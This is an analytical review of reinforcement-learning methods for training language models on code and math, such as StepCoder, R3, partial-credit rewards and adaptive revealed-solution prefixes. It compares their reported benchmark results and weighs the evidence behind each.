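StepCoder beat plain PPO by 4.4 points on APPS+. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,840 problems, the same size as the validation set. If the test set is that size, the lead is about 80 problems, or 2.8 standard errors. This is reasonably good evidence that the trained StepCoder model was better, but Dou and colleagues report only one figure per method, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs.

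Each component's contribution is less clear. CCCS alone gained 3.8 points over PPO and FGO alone gained 2.9, but together they gained only 4.4. Adding FGO to CCCS solved about 11 more problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dou and colleagues credit CCCS with the improvement on competition problems, where a reverse curriculum should help most. But the 8.6% score on those problems is consistent with solving 12 out of 140, compared with 10 for FGO alone and 7 for plain PPO. Most of StepCoder's extra successes were on introductory problems, where the original model already solved nearly half.

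Dou and colleagues also acknowledge that StepCoder takes longer to train than PPO. They don't give training times or report how PPO performs when trained for as long. R3's baseline seems to have been undertrained, and the PPO baseline here could have been too.

The gains on other benchmarks were small. StepCoder scored 78.7 on HumanEval and the original model scored 78.0, a difference of one problem out of 164. Kumar and colleagues used the same base model and training data to test plain GRPO, which neither reveals nor masks any code. They report 79.0 on HumanEval and 67.4 on MBPP, both slightly better than StepCoder. They also list a "StepCoder-mask" baseline at 78.7 and 67.0, but Dou and colleagues published the same scores for the full method, so this is probably not an independent replication. Kumar and colleagues give no results on the APPS+ test set, where StepCoder's lead was largest.

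SFT on the APPS+ reference programs did much worse, adding 0.6 points on APPS+ and cutting the HumanEval score from 78.0 to 55.5. Dou and colleagues found that most of the new errors were incorrect programs and a minority were wrong function names. StepCoder used reference programs from the same dataset without this drop in HumanEval score, presumably because it treated them as context rather than text to imitate.

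These scores all date from early 2024. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began their experiments in *Beyond Binary* with Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size that already solved 91% of HumanEval.

### Other ways to get more from the tests

CCCS makes success more common by shortening the task. Other researchers have kept the full task and tried to get more information from each attempt.

Kumar and colleagues try to find the line where a program first goes wrong. They run the model's program and the reference program on the same failing input and compare the values of their variables during execution. A second language model helps match up the two programs and identify the first real difference. They penalize only the tokens at that point. The method scored 82.1 on HumanEval, about five problems more than plain GRPO, and 68.9 on MBPP. Choosing the location at random brought the score back towards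 GRPO's, which suggests that finding the right line matters. However, some of the improvement may come from hints about the reference program's structure, which Kumar and colleagues add to their method's training prompts but not to the baselines'.

A second approach trains a reward model to judge code line by line. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled lines without human annotators. They had a language model rewrite correct MBPP programs one line at a time, sometimes preserving the line's function and sometimes changing it. They labelled a rewritten line positive if the program still passed its tests and negative if it didn't. MBPP has three tests per problem, about as many as APPS+, and some faulty lines passed all of them, so Ye and colleagues had to add tests before the labels were usable.

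The resulting reward model recognized 84% of good lines but only 65% of bad ones. Ye and colleagues then used it to train PRLCoder, a model with 770 million parameters. They conclude that process supervision clearly beats outcome supervision, but their results depend on how many attempts the model gets. With 80 attempts per problem, PRLCoder solved 63.8% of their 100 MBPP test problems, compared with 57.9% to 62.0% for models trained with outcome rewards. With one attempt, it solved 18.7%, while the best outcome-trained model solved 20.1%. On HumanEval with one attempt, PRLCoder solved 13.6% and that same model solved 13.2%. This is weak evidence for line-level rewards, and it comes from a model much smaller than StepCoder's.

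The simplest option is to give partial credit for the share of tests passed. StepCoder doesn't do this: a program that fails one test gets the same −0.3 reward as one that fails all three. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward on three models, keeping everything else the same. Partial credit sometimes sped up early training, but the final results were no better. With GRPO, switching to partial credit changed pass@1 from 40.6 to 40.9 on one model, from 46.4 to 44.2 on another and from 22.9 to 22.8 on the third. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell by about two points on all three models.

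Li and colleagues looked for the reason in 392 problems where none of the model's attempts passed every test. Partial credit should help most on these problems, because an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. Yet an update based on partial credit hardly changed the probability of a correct solution. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with nearly the right approach failed them all because of a small bug, so partial credit reinforced the brute-force program and penalized the other. A language model acting as judge found this kind of conflict in 57% of the problems.

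Wang and colleagues agree that raw partial credit can do worse than all-or-nothing rewards, but they blame the mix of tests. On more than half of the problems in one dataset, over 90% of the tests were ones that most attempts already passed. These easy tests dominate the reward, so progress on a hard test barely raises it. Their method, VeRPO, gives less weight to tests that resemble many others in difficulty and more to tests that few attempts pass. It also keeps a separate reward for passing every test.

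When the model could revise its program over several turns, VeRPO raised the score on Codeforces problems from 31.6 to 40.4 and the average across six benchmarks by 3.1 points. With a single attempt, as in StepCoder, the average gain was 1.3 points. Partial credit seems able to help if the weights are right, but estimating good weights takes many tests. APPS+ has about three per problem, which would give VeRPO very little data for estimating them. CCCS doesn't need to rank partly correct programs, because it moves the starting point only after programs pass every test.

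## Choosing how much of the solution to reveal, and when it helps

Most of the evidence for R3 and StepCoder comes from problems that the starting model could already solve fairly often. Since 2025, several teams have revealed parts of solutions on problems where the model almost always fails, mostly in mathematics and with GRPO. Their results give a better idea of when a model needs this help and how much to give it.

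### When a model needs help

Suppose G rollouts attempt a problem and a share p of them succeed. Since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − p and each wrong one gets −p, so the positive advantages add up to

$$G\,p\,(1-p).$$

The sum is zero if every rollout fails, and also if every rollout succeeds. It is largest at p = 0.5. With eight rollouts, it is 2 when four succeed and 0.875 when only one does. (Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation. The peak stays at 50% but becomes flatter, so that one success in eight gives 66% of the maximum instead of 44%.)

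This argument concerns the size of the signal and doesn't prove that a model learns best at a 50% success rate. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) tested the idea by adjusting the length of the revealed prefix to hold Qwen3-1.7B near different success rates. A 50% target gave the best accuracy on held-out problems, 48.2%, but results for targets from 37.5% to 62.5% were within the margin of error. Even a 12.5% target gave 41.9%, compared with 30.1% for plain GRPO. Raising the success rate above zero seems to matter much more than hitting the best target exactly.

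Ordinary training often fails to teach a model to solve problems it can't already solve. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the whole set, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of those 147. Before GRPO, showing it the first quarter of a stronger model's solution raised the share it solved within eight attempts from 2% to 34%.

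*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler alternatives to revealing solutions. Rewarding more varied output, loosening GRPO's limits on each update and rewarding success in any of several attempts all failed to make more hard problems solvable, and adding easier problems made things worse. The hard problems were ones that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. Plain RL on these alone raised accuracy on them to 13.6%, because an occasional success was enough to start learning. With 1,000 easier problems mixed in, accuracy on the hard ones reached only 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the rest.

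POPE, which reveals a short prefix of the solution, scored 15.5% when the model trained only on hard problems and 14.0% when easier ones were mixed in. The prefixes added only two points with the hard problems alone, but they made a large difference with the mixed set, which is closer to what developers normally use.

Outcome rewards can also greatly improve reasoning without revealed solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by GRPO using automatic checks of its answers and output format, with no SFT beforehand. The preprint reports that the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The starting model was very large and already solved some of these problems, so groups of sampled answers with no correct one were probably not the main obstacle. The DeepSeek team also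 tried process reward models but gave them up for large-scale training, because it was hard to define a reasoning step and judge whether it was correct, and because the policy could exploit a learned reward model. This supports the use of outcome rewards in R3 and StepCoder, but not the need to reveal solutions.

### Choosing the revealed length

R3 reveals the same few fractions of every solution throughout training. PrefixRL, by Setlur and colleagues, is similarly simple. It cuts a correct solution to each problem at three random points, each between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trains on the problem with each of these prefixes as well as on the original problem. Their Llama model reached a given accuracy with about half the compute of the best alternative, SFT followed by RL, even counting the compute used to generate the solutions. Later cuts make the task easier, but what the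 model learns transfers less well to the unaided problems. When the model trained only on very long prefixes, it took many more steps to improve on those problems.

POPE reveals as little as possible. Qu and colleagues try a few evenly spaced prefixes of a human-written solution and keep the shortest one that lets the starting model succeed at least once. If none does, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.

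Any fixed length goes out of date as the model improves. A prefix that gives 50% success at the start may give 100% later, when GRPO learns nothing from it. StepCoder avoids this by moving a problem's starting point once the model passes often enough. AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, searches for the right length on each problem. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the revealed share ρ, initially 0 and 1, and draws ρ at random between them. It then averages the reward over eight rollouts and compares the average $\bar r$ with a threshold τ, normally 0.5:

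$$\begin{aligned} \bar r < \tau: &\quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow \rho \\ \bar r \ge \tau: &\quad \rho_{\max} \leftarrow \rho, \quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow 0. \end{aligned}$$

Suppose the first draw reveals 60% of the solution and two of eight rollouts succeed. The next draw falls between 60% and 100%, say at 80%. If six rollouts now succeed, the upper limit drops to 80% and the lower limit returns to 0, so AdaBack will probably reveal less next time. The rule never raises the upper limit again, so AdaBack can't reveal more than 80% later, even if the model gets worse at that problem. On GSM8K, values of the threshold τ from 0.1 to 0.9 all led to about the same final accuracy.

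A search like this needs many visits to each problem. In Beliaev's experiments the model saw each problem only two or three times, so Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, adjusts one shared length for the whole training set. Every ten updates, it takes the recent success rate $s_t$ and draws a straight line through the last two measurements to estimate which length would give 50%:

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + (0.5 - s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t - \rho_{t-1}}{s_t - s_{t-1}}.$$

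If revealing 60% of the solution gave a 70% success rate and revealing 55% gave 62%, the formula would give 47.5% as the next amount to reveal, but the method limits each change to five percentage points, so it would use 50%. Harder problems get up to 15 points more than the shared length and easier ones up to 15 points less, based on a test before training.

On the held-out problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.2% with fixed prefix lengths in the style of PrefixRL and 48.2% with AdaPrefix-GRPO. Adjusting only the shared length, without the individual corrections, gave 45.3%, so most of the improvement came from following the model's progress. Smaller models gained more. Accuracy rose from 19.6% with GRPO to 41.8% with AdaPrefix-GRPO at 0.6 billion parameters, and from 54.9% to 64.1% at 4 billion.

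These comparisons give every method the same training compute but don't count AdaPrefix-GRPO's preparation. For the 1.7B model, the preparation takes roughly 38,000 attempts, compared with about 57,000 in the entire GRPO run. Attempts that don't lead to an update use only about a quarter as much compute, so the preparation would add at most around a sixth to the total. This extra compute can't explain the gap, because GRPO stayed far behind even with about twice the compute. The results need replication, since Beliaev has not released the training code and ran most of the variants only once.

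### Getting the model to work unaided

A model can learn to solve a problem without help even if the revealed prefix never gets shorter. Qu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models restating, questioning and revisiting the steps they are given, so an attempt that starts partway through still includes some practice on the early steps. To test this, the researchers told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning the revealed part. It then did better with the prefix and worse without it.

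They conclude that reasoning models don't need an adaptive schedule like AdaBack's. Their evidence shows that a fixed prefix can work, but it doesn't rule out that an adaptive one would work better, as Beliaev's results suggest.

Every method also includes some unaided practice. R3 reveals nothing in a fifth or a sixth of its training examples, PrefixRL in a quarter and POPE in half. AdaBack reveals nothing in 10% of cases, regardless of what its search selects, because learning was slower without this. AdaPrefix-GRPO caps the revealed share and lowers the cap to zero over the last fifth of training. Without this final phase, accuracy was 44.8% instead of 48.2%, so most of the gain had already carried over to unaided problems.

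Zhu and Han found that AdaBack stalls on problems the model couldn't solve at the start. The share of unaided attempts rose to about 40% and stayed there. AdaBack reveals more of the solution after a failure, so it tends to settle at a length the model can manage. Their alternative, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), reveals a random number of steps between zero and a limit. It lowers the limit to that number whenever at least half the rollouts succeed, and ignores failures. By the end of training, about 60% of its attempts were unaided.

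### How R3 compares with later methods

Amani and colleagues built an artificial task that suits a reverse curriculum. The model receives 16 binary digits and writes 16 pairs of digits. It can choose the first digit of each pair freely, but the second must show whether three digits add up to an odd or even number: the first digit of the pair, the matching input digit and the second digit of the previous pair. A model that guesses gets each pair right half the time and the whole sequence once in 65,536 attempts.

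With Llama 3.2 1B, AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3 took more than 16,000 iterations to reach a reward of 0.8 out of 1, and SFT followed by plain RL stayed at 0.1, the reward for correct formatting alone. R3 therefore solved the sparse-reward problem that plain RL could not, but very slowly. Much of the delay probably comes from R3 spreading its attempts evenly across starting points. Once the model has learned the last few pairs, only about one attempt in sixteen starts one pair earlier, where the model has the best chance of learning something new. AdaBack concentrates its attempts near that point.

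The differences were much smaller in mathematics. The table shows test accuracy in percent for Llama 3 models. R3 and AdaBack started from the base model here, without SFT.

| Dataset | Model size | Plain RL | SFT, then RL | R3 | AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1B | 7.9 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 63.7 | 72.7 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| MATH | 1B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| MATH | 3B | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
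| DeepScaleR | 1B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 3B | 6.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

R3 beat SFT followed by RL in five of the six cases, but only once by more than 1.5 points. It scored slightly higher than AdaBack on GSM8K, the easiest dataset, and lower on DeepScaleR, the hardest. Amani and colleagues suggest that R3 benefits from the clean line breaks between steps in GSM8K, whereas solutions in the other two datasets are long and irregular. They also expect a schedule to matter more when few training examples are easy.

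In September 2026, Zhu and Han tested a mixture modelled on R3. They trained on 128 of the problems that Qwen3-1.7B had never solved, revealing anywhere from none to all of the steps in a solution by DeepSeek-V3.2. The model saw these steps as a hint and then wrote a complete solution, unlike in the original R3. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the R3-style mixture scored 45.2%, AdaBack 45.8% and MFC 47.3%. Plain GRPO, trained on all 2,000 problems, scored 44.3%. With Qwen3-0.6B, the mixture scored 30.6%, slightly below GRPO's 31.3%, while AdaBack and MFC still scored higher than GRPO.

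The three schedules used the same problems, so the comparison between them is fair, and the R3-style mixture came last both times. The comparison with GRPO is less direct because GRPO trained on different problems and without hints.

### Where revealed prefixes stop helping

AdaBack brought no benefit when plain RL quickly solved nearly all the training problems. This happened with Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on MATH and with both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Amani and colleagues suspect that these models had seen much of the material before. Instruction tuning alone doesn't rule out a benefit, because POPE works with an instruction-tuned model and relies on its ability to follow the instruction to continue a partial solution. The benefit depends on whether the problems are still hard for the particular model.

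In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that gradually shortening hints can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial if the difficulty is spread over the stages. A single very unlikely step would still account for most of the samples. The proof assumes that the starting model gives roughly equal probability to every option at each step. This assumption fits some puzzles well, but it fits a mathematical proof that depends on one unlikely idea much less well.

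Usable demonstrations must also be available. Zhu and Han had to drop 11 of their 147 problems because DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to solve them. Human solutions are often written in a style very different from the model's own reasoning, which makes them poor text to imitate. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the model had 2.0% accuracy on the hard problems after SFT on full human solutions, compared with 13.6% after plain RL. The same solutions worked as prefixes because training did not push the model to reproduce them.

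A model can even abandon a revealed approach. On one problem in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, the prefixes initially led the model to use the Erdős–Gallai theorem in about 90% of its answers, but during training it gradually switched to another theorem that it had rarely tried. However, Qu and colleagues expect prefixes to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to follow the solution.

In programming, a model may be able to copy the revealed code. Suppose a reference program checks a chess rook's horizontal moves and then its vertical ones. A model that sees the first check can produce the second by swapping the coordinates, without learning how to write either from scratch. The later experiments described here don't show how common this is, because their training problems all came from mathematics or the artificial digit task.

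### From written solutions to agents

In November 2026, Du and colleagues extended the reverse curriculum to agents, models that act over many turns. Their agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and bought products in WebShop, a simulated online store. Once the agent can complete most tasks from the beginning, a second stage trains it on situations it reaches by itself.

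They also changed how training assigns credit. From one starting point, the agent tries eight short sequences of actions, then makes two attempts to finish the task from each distinct situation it reaches. Early actions get credit according to how often the agent succeeds from the situation they lead to. Later actions get credit only by comparison with the other attempt from the same situation. This separates credit for a good opening from credit for a good finish, which R3 doesn't do within the part the model writes.

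With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method completed 80.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8% for GRPO, although the GRPO figure comes from another paper. The reverse curriculum alone reached 68.8%. Adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and the new credit assignment raised it to 80.2%. On ALFWorld, the full method reached 90.1%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO.

The reverse stage also narrowed the agent's behavior. Early in that stage, eight openings led to about four distinct situations, but the number fell to 2.2 late in the stage as the agent settled onto the demonstration's path. It rose to 6.7 at the start of the second stage. This is direct evidence for the worry that a reverse curriculum gives a model too little practice away from the known solution.

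The method still needs demonstrations and restarts, and if every attempt to finish fails, both kinds of credit are zero, just as in GRPO.
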